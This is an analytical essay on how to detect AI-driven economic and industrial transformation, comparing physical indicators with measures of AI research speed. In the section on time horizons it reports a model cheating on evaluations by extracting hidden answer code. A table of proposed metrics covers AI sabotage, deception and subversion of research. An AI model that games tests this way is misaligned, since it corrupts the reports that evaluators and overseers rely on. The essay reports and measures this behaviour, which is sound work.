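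Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends and found that capital's share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would need more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near. In the published introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he calls this conclusion tentative and says that the tests can give early warning.

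The dates deserve less weight than the tests. Nordhaus calls his projection of capital's share primitive, and extrapolating a steady trend can't predict an acceleration, which is what he wanted to date. A commenter on the forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* also objects that he relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. The rise in capital's share may not reflect automation either, since Nordhaus notes that some analysts attribute much of it to housing or measurement errors.

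He also looked for an acceleration on the demand side, using consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. Growth would speed up if people spent a rising share of their money on the goods whose production improved fastest. Those goods slightly lost share instead, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This is Baumol's cost disease again, with a small effect so far.

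### How the Transformation Tracker scores an indicator

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs a monthly version of this exercise, the Transformation Tracker. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It drops the elasticity of substitution, which is hard to estimate promptly, and the capital-output ratio, which could move in either direction. It also leaves out unmeasured productivity growth because regular estimates are hard to find, though the lab hopes to add an estimate from its own research. The tracker adds several new series, for a total of twelve, all for the United States.

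For each indicator, the lab compares the latest value with the range that ordinary fluctuations could produce. It first converts shares with the logit function, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because simulating raw percentages could produce impossible values above 100%. On the converted scale, a rise from 40% to 45% counts as 0.20 and a rise from 90% to 95% as 0.75.

The lab then fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It models deviations from the line as autoregressive, meaning each deviation depends partly on earlier ones. If 80% of a deviation carries over to the next period, a shock that lifts the series by 1 point still lifts it by about half a point three periods later (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A method that ignored this persistence would mistake many ordinary booms for breaks.

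About two decades of data cannot determine a trend precisely. To allow for this, the lab generates many artificial histories from the fitted model and refits the model to each one. Each refitted model then simulates values for the years after 2019. The lab holds the trend flat at its 2010 level instead of extending it, and the simulated values fluctuate around that level.

In the last step, the lab compares a one-year average of the real data with one-year averages of the simulations. A real average at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated averages counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. One at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

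| Indicator | Reading, July 2026 | Physical? |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | No |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | No |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | No |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | No |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share | Neutral | No |
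| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Partly |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | No |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | No |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Yes |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Yes |

In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the evidence from two indicators as strong, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall. In May, according to its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), two were strong, three mild and seven neutral. The change came from the real interest rate, which moved from neutral to mild. In theory, expectations of explosive growth should raise the rate, because people who expect to be much richer soon will save only if they earn a high return. Heavy government borrowing can raise it too.

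Only the two energy series count physical quantities. The equipment share measures the value of machines at current prices, so higher computer prices can raise it even if no one installs more computers. It also fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since only recovered to its level of the early 2000s. The network-adjusted capital shares are the closest in the table to the idea of a self-replicating loop, but they measure income. A tracker of industrial growth would need to add machinery output, building times and hours of human work per robot.

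### Why an old trend can count as strong evidence

Centring the simulations on 2010 has a large effect on indicators with a long upward trend. Suppose that the trend of a series stood at 36 in 2010 and rises by 0.3 a year, and that the simulated values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The 95th percentile is then 36 + 1.645 × 2 = 39.3. The trend alone takes the series past this cut-off in 2021 and to 40.8 by 2026, which scores as strong evidence even if the trend has not changed since 1997. If the simulations followed the trend upwards instead, 40.8 would be at the 50th percentile and count as neutral.

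The two strong readings in July 2026 were capital's share and the share of software and R&D. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes both as continuing their historical upward trends, so neither is evidence of a break from trend.

The lab chose this rule because it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. That is defensible, since in Nordhaus's model capital's share rises steadily for decades before growth takes off. But the share would also rise steadily if housing were the cause, and its rise began long before current AI. The rule makes more sense for indicators that used to fall, because they have to climb back above their 2010 level before they count as evidence of transformation.

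A direct test for a break adds a possible change of slope to the trend:

*y* = *b* + *ct* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *T*)

The series rises by *c* a year before the date *T* and by *c* + *d* a year after it, so an estimate of *d* well above zero indicates an acceleration. Nordhaus ran regressions of this type on capital's share, with possible breaks in 1990 and 2000. The analyst should choose *T* before looking at the data, because anyone who tries every year and picks the one with the largest break will find breaks even in random numbers. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a natural choice of *T* for office work, but physical industry has no equivalent date yet.

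### False alarms

An indicator with no underlying change has a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile. If all twelve indicators are independent, the chance that none exceeds it is 0.95¹² = 0.54, so at least one will give a false strong reading 46% of the time. On average, 0.6 indicators will exceed the 95th percentile and 2.4 will exceed the 80th.

In July 2026, six of the twelve indicators were at or above the 80th percentile. If the indicators were independent and nothing had changed, six or more would rank that high only about 2% of the time. However, the two strong readings probably rank that high because of the centring on 2010, which would weaken the evidence of transformation. Without them, four of the remaining ten indicators reached the 80th percentile, and at least four would do so by chance 12% of the time.

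The indicators are not independent either. Output growth, labour productivity and total factor productivity all use the same output data and tend to rise together in a boom. Primary energy consumption includes the fuel that power stations burn to generate electricity. The two network-adjusted shares come from the same input-output accounts.

Correlation between indicators does not change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them tend to occur together. Suppose the twelve indicators form four independent groups of three, and the indicators in each group always move together.

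| Chance result when nothing has changed | Twelve independent indicators | Four groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| At least one at or above the 95th percentile | 46% | 19% |
| At least six at or above the 80th percentile | 2% | 18% |
| Average number at or above the 80th percentile | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A single alarm becomes less likely, but a cluster of six becomes about nine times as likely. Several simultaneous alarms are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, unless the indicators use different data and respond to different influences. A simultaneous rise in machinery output and electricity use outside the AI supply chain would be more persuasive than a rise in three measures of productivity.

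Chance doesn't explain everything in the July readings. Chance alone would put an average of 2.4 of the twelve indicators at or below the 20th percentile, which counts as contradictory evidence, but none were that low. Again, the upward trends and the correlations account for at least part of the lack of low readings.

Monthly updates create more chances for false alarms. Because the lab averages each indicator over a year, successive readings overlap heavily and don't count as separate tests. But even with one independent reading a year, an indicator that hasn't departed from its trend has a 40% chance of passing the 95th percentile at least once in ten years.

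A simple correction is to divide the acceptable risk among the indicators. To keep the chance of any false alarm at a given reading below 5%, the cut-off for each of the 12 indicators would have to rise to about the 99.6th percentile (5% / 12 ≈ 0.4%). This works however the indicators are correlated, but it could delay a genuine warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that its indicators are consistent with AI-driven explosive growth but not necessarily proof of it.

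### Other causes of a real break

A break from trend that is not due to chance may still have a cause other than AI. Several other influences on industry can produce the same headline figures, but each affects the detailed data differently.

| Rival cause | Typical traces |
|---|---|
| Subsidies | Investment rises in eligible products and falls when projects finish, as in American factory construction after 2022 |
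| Tariffs | Imports surge before the tariff starts and then drop; output rises mainly in protected products, often with higher prices |
| Electrification | Electricity use rises while fuel use falls and output barely changes |
| Recovery from a shock | Growth is fast for a year or two, but output only returns to its earlier path |
| China's industrial policy | Capacity grows in favoured industries, even in firms that use little AI, and export prices fall |

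The effects of China's industrial policy are the hardest of these to separate from AI-driven transformation. Subsidised Chinese factories can raise output and lower prices on world markets without any improvement in how they work. Economists usually take that combination as evidence that production has become cheaper, which AI should also achieve. The Chinese government also promotes robots and AI directly, so the industries it favours are often the ones where AI would have its effect. Measuring hours of human work per unit of output would help to separate the effects of subsidies from those of AI, because a subsidy can lower a product's price without reducing the labour that goes into it. But hours may also fall because the subsidy paid for labour-saving machines that don't use AI.

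### Comparing industries by exposure to AI

One way to remove the influence of recessions and interest rates is to compare industries that AI can affect a lot with industries it can hardly affect. If growth in output per hour rises from 1% to 4% a year in the exposed group and from 1% to 2% in the other, the estimated effect of AI is (4 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 2 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that growth would have changed by the same amount in both groups without AI.

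The best-developed example concerns jobs rather than factories. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows employment in 25,000 American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 3.8% a year since November 2022, while employment in the least exposed has grown by 2.0% a year, a gap of 5.8 percentage points. Among workers of all ages, employment is growing in both groups of occupations, and the gap is only 0.9 points.

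An updated version of the underlying research puts the employment gap for young workers at 19% by mid-2026, according to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), a Greek news article. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies or adjust for remote work and rising interest rates. But it narrows when they adjust for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. The researchers call their results descriptive, not causal.

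Other economists reach different conclusions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which exposure to remote work explains the decline in junior hiring. It also cites Tucker, who found that hiring of young workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of these trends may have begun earlier. Johnston and Makridis found that sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs. Researchers with millions of payroll records still disagree, so a comparison of a few dozen manufacturing industries is unlikely to settle whether AI is the cause.

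Manufacturing would also need a different measure of exposure. The payroll research uses scores for how much language models could affect each occupation, which are a poor guide to whether a robot can do a welder's job. A better measure would be the share of an industry's working hours spent on tasks that robots can already do reliably. The comparison should also exclude the AI supply chain, where growth from building AI infrastructure would look like change caused by using AI.

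Even a good comparison of industries exposed and unexposed to AI can miss effects that all industries share. If AI makes machine tools cheaper, furniture makers benefit even if they never use AI. Their gain raises growth in the unexposed group, which lowers the estimated effect of AI. The error would be largest in an industrial explosion, when cheap machines would spread everywhere, but by then the change would be obvious in aggregate data.

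### Comparing plants by when they adopt

Adoption dates provide a better test than exposure scores. Suppose one car-parts plant adopts an AI scheduling system in 2027 and a similar plant adopts it in 2029. In 2028 a boom raises output per hour by 4% at the second plant, while the first plant gains 9%. The difference suggests that the AI system added 5 percentage points. If the second plant makes a similar extra gain in 2030, the year after it adopts the system, a subsidy or a boom is unlikely to explain the extra gains, since either would usually affect both plants in the same calendar year.

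The main weakness of comparing plants that adopt AI with those that don't is that firms choose when to adopt. A plant with a capable manager and a full order book may install AI first and would have grown faster anyway. Comparing the plants in the years before adoption helps show whether the adopters were already pulling ahead, which would make their later growth poor evidence of AI's effect. A company with many plants could get better evidence by choosing at random which ones get the system first. The comparison also has to run for several years, since the American plants that McElheran and colleagues studied became less productive just after adopting industrial AI.

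Studies of adoption can cast doubt on a pattern that seemed clear in studies of exposure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found the same differences between age groups in Denmark as in the United States, but changes within firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged the use of AI. If AI caused the differences, they should be larger where employers promote it. In the United States, however, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. The studies may disagree partly because encouraging workers to use a chatbot is different from building AI into a firm's operations.

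### Growth accounting and the data-centre boom

Economists can look for the causes of output growth with growth accounting, which divides that growth into three parts: capital's share of income times the growth of capital, labour's share times the growth of labour, and the growth of total factor productivity. If capital's share is 40% and a wave of data-centre construction raises growth in the capital stock from 2.5% to 5% a year, output growth rises by one percentage point (0.4 × 2.5), and total factor productivity need not change. If AI instead helped existing factories make more with the same machines and staff, total factor productivity would rise.

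This makes growth accounting a good way to identify a modest transformation, but not an industrial explosion. If machines did all the work, output would grow in proportion to the capital stock, and growth accounting would attribute most of the growth to capital. It would give a similar result for an enormous build-out that still relied on human workers. Distinguishing the two would require evidence on capital's share of income and on how much human labour remained in production.

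A related calculation adds up spending instead of inputs. GDP equals consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. A company that installs a $10 million server from Taiwan adds $10 million to investment and $10 million to imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American GDP. Statisticians subtract imports because GDP counts only domestic production. Counting only the investment therefore overstates the AI boom's contribution.

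Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts capital expenditure by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at 1.33% of American GDP in 2025 and 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026. To convert these shares into a contribution to growth, we can suppose that nominal GDP grew by 5% between the two periods. Spending in 2026 would then equal 2.3 × 1.05 = 2.4% of 2025 GDP, an increase of about 1.1 percentage points.

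That increase still includes spending abroad. More than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, so three-quarters is a reasonable guess for the US share of the increase. Epoch AI's estimates imply that servers and networks make up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. The share of this equipment that is imported matters most.

| What the calculation includes | Contribution to growth, percentage points |
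|---|---|
| All capital spending by the five companies | 1.1 |
| Three-quarters of it, as the American part | 0.8 |
| American part, minus imports if half the equipment comes from abroad | 0.5 |
| American part, minus imports if all the equipment comes from abroad | 0.3 |

These figures are rough, partly because the five companies also build things other than AI data centres and many other companies invest in AI. But they show how the same boom can seem to account for either more than a fifth of nominal growth or about a twentieth. Soto and colleagues' findings on net imports of computers are consistent with this.

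Rising prices further reduce the contribution to real growth, because some of the extra spending went to higher prices rather than more equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that demand from data centres has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Together with higher software prices, these increases have been large enough to raise headline inflation.

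Even an exact figure for AI's contribution to growth would not measure how much smaller the economy would be without AI. If nobody had built the data centres, some of the electricians and money would have gone into other projects, but construction workers also spend their wages, which adds to demand elsewhere. All of this growth comes from the build-out rather than from AI transforming industry.

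Transformation should show up in productivity, but the timing of recent productivity growth so far counts against AI as its cause. Carollo and colleagues find that American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, mostly before generative AI spread. They estimate that AI's effect on aggregate productivity is still small, which fits their finding that most firms use it lightly or not at all. But they think large and lasting effects are likely, and that productivity growth may rise further over the next several years as firms learn to use the technology.

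## How physical indicators compare with measures of AI research speed

American productivity statistics show little effect of AI so far, while measures of AI research have risen quickly. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If such research eventually transforms industry, measures of it could give years of warning. The length of that warning depends on how reliable the measures are and how quickly factories and power stations respond.

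### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model. It fits a curve on which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. In a simple form,

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*k*

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls with length. If *k* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours, because 80% means odds of four to one.

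Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original series. But the method can estimate a horizon only if the task set includes tasks the model usually fails, and few such tasks were left by early 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers 15 months of progress. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

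In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that progress remains exponential on some tasks, but that models are weaker where the work needs judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Longer tasks will probably make measurement harder still, because someone has to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes.

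Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on another 20. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the testers drop those 20 tasks. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on this choice.

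In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to support forecasts. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes. He also objects that the human testers were a small, biased sample. This objection affects the estimated length of the time horizons more than their growth rate. If the testers took twice as long as typical specialists, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

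Data from inside OpenAI support the criticism about artificial tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the typical lengths of these tasks are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve like the one METR uses gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The doubling time is five months, close to METR's, but the horizon is far shorter than the 16 hours or more on METR's tasks.

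The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because success on long tasks improved more than success on short ones. At that pace it would double in about 19 months. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data, and because researchers may have handed over harder work as the agents improved. But Naam also finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied.

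### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). A statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability, so that a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability. The index can therefore still track progress after models have mastered the older tests, as long as people keep writing harder ones. Its zero is arbitrary, like zero degrees Celsius, so a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80.

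The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024 according to Epoch AI, and that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The second rate is only 17% higher, and the two versions may use different tests, so the difference is weak evidence of acceleration.

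The scores that go into such an index can depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software tailored to OpenAI's models but 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral version, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Both results are valid, but they measure different things, so a trend line that switched from one to the other would show a false jump.

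### How much of the research AI does

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates how much AI contributes to AI research, which neither horizons nor benchmark scores show. It divides the research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

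Anthropic applied this scale to its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records. The resulting R&D Automation Index is the share of AI research and development at level 4, where Claude "leads". This share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

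The share of tasks above a cut-off can jump after a modest improvement in the model. If Claude had been just below level 4 on many tasks in February, a slightly better model could have reached level 4 on all of them by August. Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such figures and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

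Nor does a share of work translate directly into speed. If AI does a share *s* of the work *f* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by

1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s* / *f*].

With *s* = 0.26, even infinitely fast AI would raise the speed by only 35%. To double the speed, people would also have to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast. This formula, known as Amdahl's law, expresses the same idea as Jones and Tonetti's weak links. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

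### Measured acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure the pace of research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

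The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 it has risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2.

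The estimate depends partly on models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's figure was 1.7 before METR added newer unreleased models, and Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the comparison period may have been unusually slow. More seriously, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must trust METR's judgement.

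Staff opinions are much less reliable than the index. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most systematic plan for better data. It proposes 14 metrics for the extent to which AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems, and for the effects of this automation. The last column summarises the paper's assessment of how easy each metric would be to collect.

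| Metric | What it records | Ease of collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI R&D tests | AI's scores on research tasks | High |
| 2. Team comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate |
| 3. Oversight tests | Share of deliberate sabotage that monitoring catches | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment tests | AI's tendency to deceive, sabotage or exploit flaws in tests | High |
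| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Moderate to high |
| 6. Staff surveys | Self-reported use and time saved | High |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | Moderate |
| 9. Defects | Errors in AI-made work, by level of human review | Low to moderate |
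| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Low to moderate |
| 11. Headcount | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high |
| 12. Use of computing | Division of computing power among activities | Fairly easy |
| 13. Capital share | Computing as a share of R&D spending | Fairly easy |
| 14. Permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each needs | Fairly easy |

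Several of these metrics mainly concern whether people can still check the work. If AI takes part in more of a company's major decisions and defects also increase, the company has a problem even if its research is no faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive metrics to governments confidentially, possibly with industry totals published.

Metric 13 resembles the capital share of an industrial supply chain, and both can rise because of price changes alone. If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers, the capital share is 80%. If higher chip prices raise the computing bill to $12 billion, the share rises to 86% with no extra automation. Researcher headcount is also ambiguous, because researchers may become more valuable just before AI can replace them. Chan and colleagues expect that employment could rise as long as some essential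 work still needs people, much as factories might keep hiring while AI directs their workers.

Time records would be harder to misread. If researchers spent far fewer hours writing code and far more reviewing AI-written code, that would be strong evidence of automation. The equivalent in industry is the hours of human work per robot or per building. No one regularly publishes either figure.

Companies have begun to publish some measures of AI research speed. Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of its computing for AI research went to safety work in one week of July 2026. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. However, this measures use, and a researcher who runs twice as many agents may not get twice as much done.

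### The same questions for both families

| Question | Research speed | Physical industry |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures it? | AI companies, METR, Epoch AI | Statistical agencies, grid operators, trade bodies |
| How often? | At model releases and in irregular reports | Monthly to yearly; every few years for input-output tables |
| In what unit? | Task length, index points, share of work | Tonnes, megawatts, machines, deflated dollars |
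| With what delay? | Days after a release, but sometimes months after the model exists | Weeks for factory output, months for robots, years for input-output tables |
| Is there an upper limit? | The hardest tests available, or 100% for a share | None for quantities, except physical resources |
| How can it flatter? | Favourable test software, undetected cheating, self-assessment | Generous deflators, broad definitions, speculative applications |

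Measures of AI research speed are less timely than they look. Anthropic finished training one of the unreleased models in July 2026, about four months before METR's report. With a doubling time of four months, a public time horizon that is four months behind is only half the true one. A robot count that appears nine months late is off by about 7% if the stock doubles every eight years. Annual robot statistics are therefore more up to date when the delay is measured as a fraction of the doubling time.

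Research measures are also less independent than metered electricity, because outsiders can test an unreleased model only with its developer's permission. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. METR is funded mainly by philanthropy but accepts free computing credits from the large AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days, Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

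Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work within the company with access comparable to its employees'. That would help with verification, though the public would still depend on what Anthropic allowed the evaluators to publish.

A company can have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. Rapid progress impresses investors, but Anthropic has promised to have costly security measures in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August it had not reached that point. METR's central estimate for October puts it at about that point. Because the bias could run in either direction, readers can't correct for it by discounting the company's published figures by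 a fixed amount.

Some physical indicators are no better than measures of AI research speed. Counts of humanoid robots come largely from their makers and differ by a factor of two, and the queue to connect to the Texas grid consisted mostly of speculative requests. Only certain physical series, such as metered electricity and factory output counted in units, have an advantage over the research measures.

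### Doubling times

| Family | Measure | Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Share of work | Under 6 weeks, February to August 2026 |
| Research | METR's 50% horizon, original series | Task length | 4 months |
| Research | OpenAI's agents, 50% success | Task length | About 5 months |
| Research | OpenAI's agents, 80% success | Task length | About 19 months |
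| Research | Efficiency of AI algorithms | Computing needed | 1 year or less |
| Research | Epoch Capabilities Index | Index points | None; 14 points a year |
| Physical | Humanoid production | Robots a year | 6 months |
| Physical | AI data-centre sites tracked by the IEA | Megawatts | 7 months |
| Physical | US data-centre construction | Dollars a year | Just over 1 year |
| Physical | Industrial robots in use | Robots | 8 years |
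| Physical | US machinery output | Real output | 10 years |
| Physical | World electricity consumption | Terawatt-hours | 23 years |
| Physical | US manufacturing capacity, 2023 to 2026 | Real output | About 140 years |

AI research is not necessarily moving 30 times as fast as machinery production, because that ratio depends on the scale used to measure AI progress. Two megawatts are twice one megawatt, but a model that can do eight-hour tasks is not obviously twice as useful as one that can do four-hour tasks. If usefulness grew with the square root of task length, it would double every eight months instead of every four. If the Epoch index rises by 14 points a year while task length doubles three times, each doubling corresponds to just under 5 points, and the same progress appears as an exponential curve when plotted as task length and a straight line when plotted on the index.

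Another problem is that the 26% share in the top row can't double twice without exceeding 100%, so its doubling time is almost useless for predicting future growth. Humanoid production has no such ceiling, but it started from almost nothing.

Comparing each measure with its own past avoids some of these difficulties. Anthropic's index is rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Growth in American data-centre construction went from 18.4% to 94% in a year, about a 3.9-fold increase when both rates are expressed as continuously compounded growth. Manufacturing capacity grew by about 0.5% a year from 2023 to 2026, a quarter of its average rate since 1972. These ratios have no units, but they still depend on the choice of base period. They suggest that research and data-centre construction have accelerated, while growth in American manufacturing capacity has not.

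### Why physical change could come later

In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI will automate cognitive work before physical work, for three reasons. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical industry does. Office work leaves documents, meeting notes and possibly screen recordings that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather. Purely virtual tasks also avoid many real-world frictions.

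They expect the physical loop to run more slowly once it starts. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, but the inventor of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to manufacture millions. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI system.

The underlying technologies also improve at different rates. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Together, these trends double the AI work a dollar buys about every eight months. They estimate that robot technology's efficiency doubles every one to four years, which is 1.5 to 6 times as long as those eight months. The robot figure is a guess, since they found no trustworthy data on how robot costs fall with production.

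The readings in late 2026 fit the predicted delay, because research has sped up while the number of industrial robots is growing by only about 9% a year. But they would look the same if AI never had much effect on industry, so the prediction is hard to refute until the delay is due to end.

### Links in the other direction

AI research depends on physical industry because running copies of a model takes chips and power, even though making the copies takes almost no resources. Suppose a data centre can run a million copies. If algorithms become twice as efficient in a year, the same data centre can run two million, so research could speed up for a while without any new construction. More chips would increase the gain, and some experiments need a lot of computing power however many researchers are available.

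Slow physical industry could therefore hold back research. Waits of up to five years for gas turbines would matter more if AI companies could use ten times as much power next year. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind several times during the assessment. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for judging how much research depends on the build-out.

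AI research depends on chip factories and power plants, so it would speed up if robots eventually built them quickly. Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to have this effect by increasing the supply of energy and computing. Physical industry would then drive AI research as well as follow it.

Physical change could also begin before robots are ready, with AI directing human workers. This requires only cognitive ability from the AI, so it could follow closely behind progress in research. Davidson and Hadshar think firms could introduce it quite quickly, subject to regulation and people's willingness to adapt. If workers wore cameras so that AI could advise them, they would also produce recordings of physical work, and a shortage of such data is thought to delay robots. It is uncertain how useful the recordings would be, because they wouldn't capture how hard a hand grips.

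These links weaken the claim that physical change starts later, but they do less to weaken the claim that it is slower. The first effects on building times or output per hour might appear within a few years of rapid research progress, perhaps after an initial dip like the one McElheran and colleagues found. Making many more machines would still require people or other machines to build the factories.

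### Reading the two families together

In the table below, the physical readings exclude the AI supply chain, and the build-out has its own columns.

| Research | Other physical industry | Build-out growing | Build-out stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | Consistent with an early industrial explosion, if war and subsidies are not the cause | AI may be improving existing factories; lack of chips could soon slow research |
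| Fast | Slow | Physical change is delayed or will stay small | Better algorithms are carrying research, perhaps temporarily |
| Slow | Fast | Industry may be adopting existing AI, or growing for other reasons | War, subsidies or ordinary automation are more likely causes |
| Slow | Slow | Investment is ahead of results | AI is having little further effect |

The December 2026 readings fit the second row, with the build-out growing. Fast research makes later physical change more likely, but how much more likely depends on whether AI's coding abilities carry over to machines and building sites. AI's performance on tasks that are hard to check automatically is a better guide to that than another rise in a coding score, because AI has improved most on work with clear tests, and building sites have few of those.

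AI could be the cause of fast growth in other industries even when AI research looks slow, because companies may still be learning to use models from several years earlier, as happened with steam and electricity. Comparing plants that adopted AI at different times could detect this delayed effect even after research had stalled.

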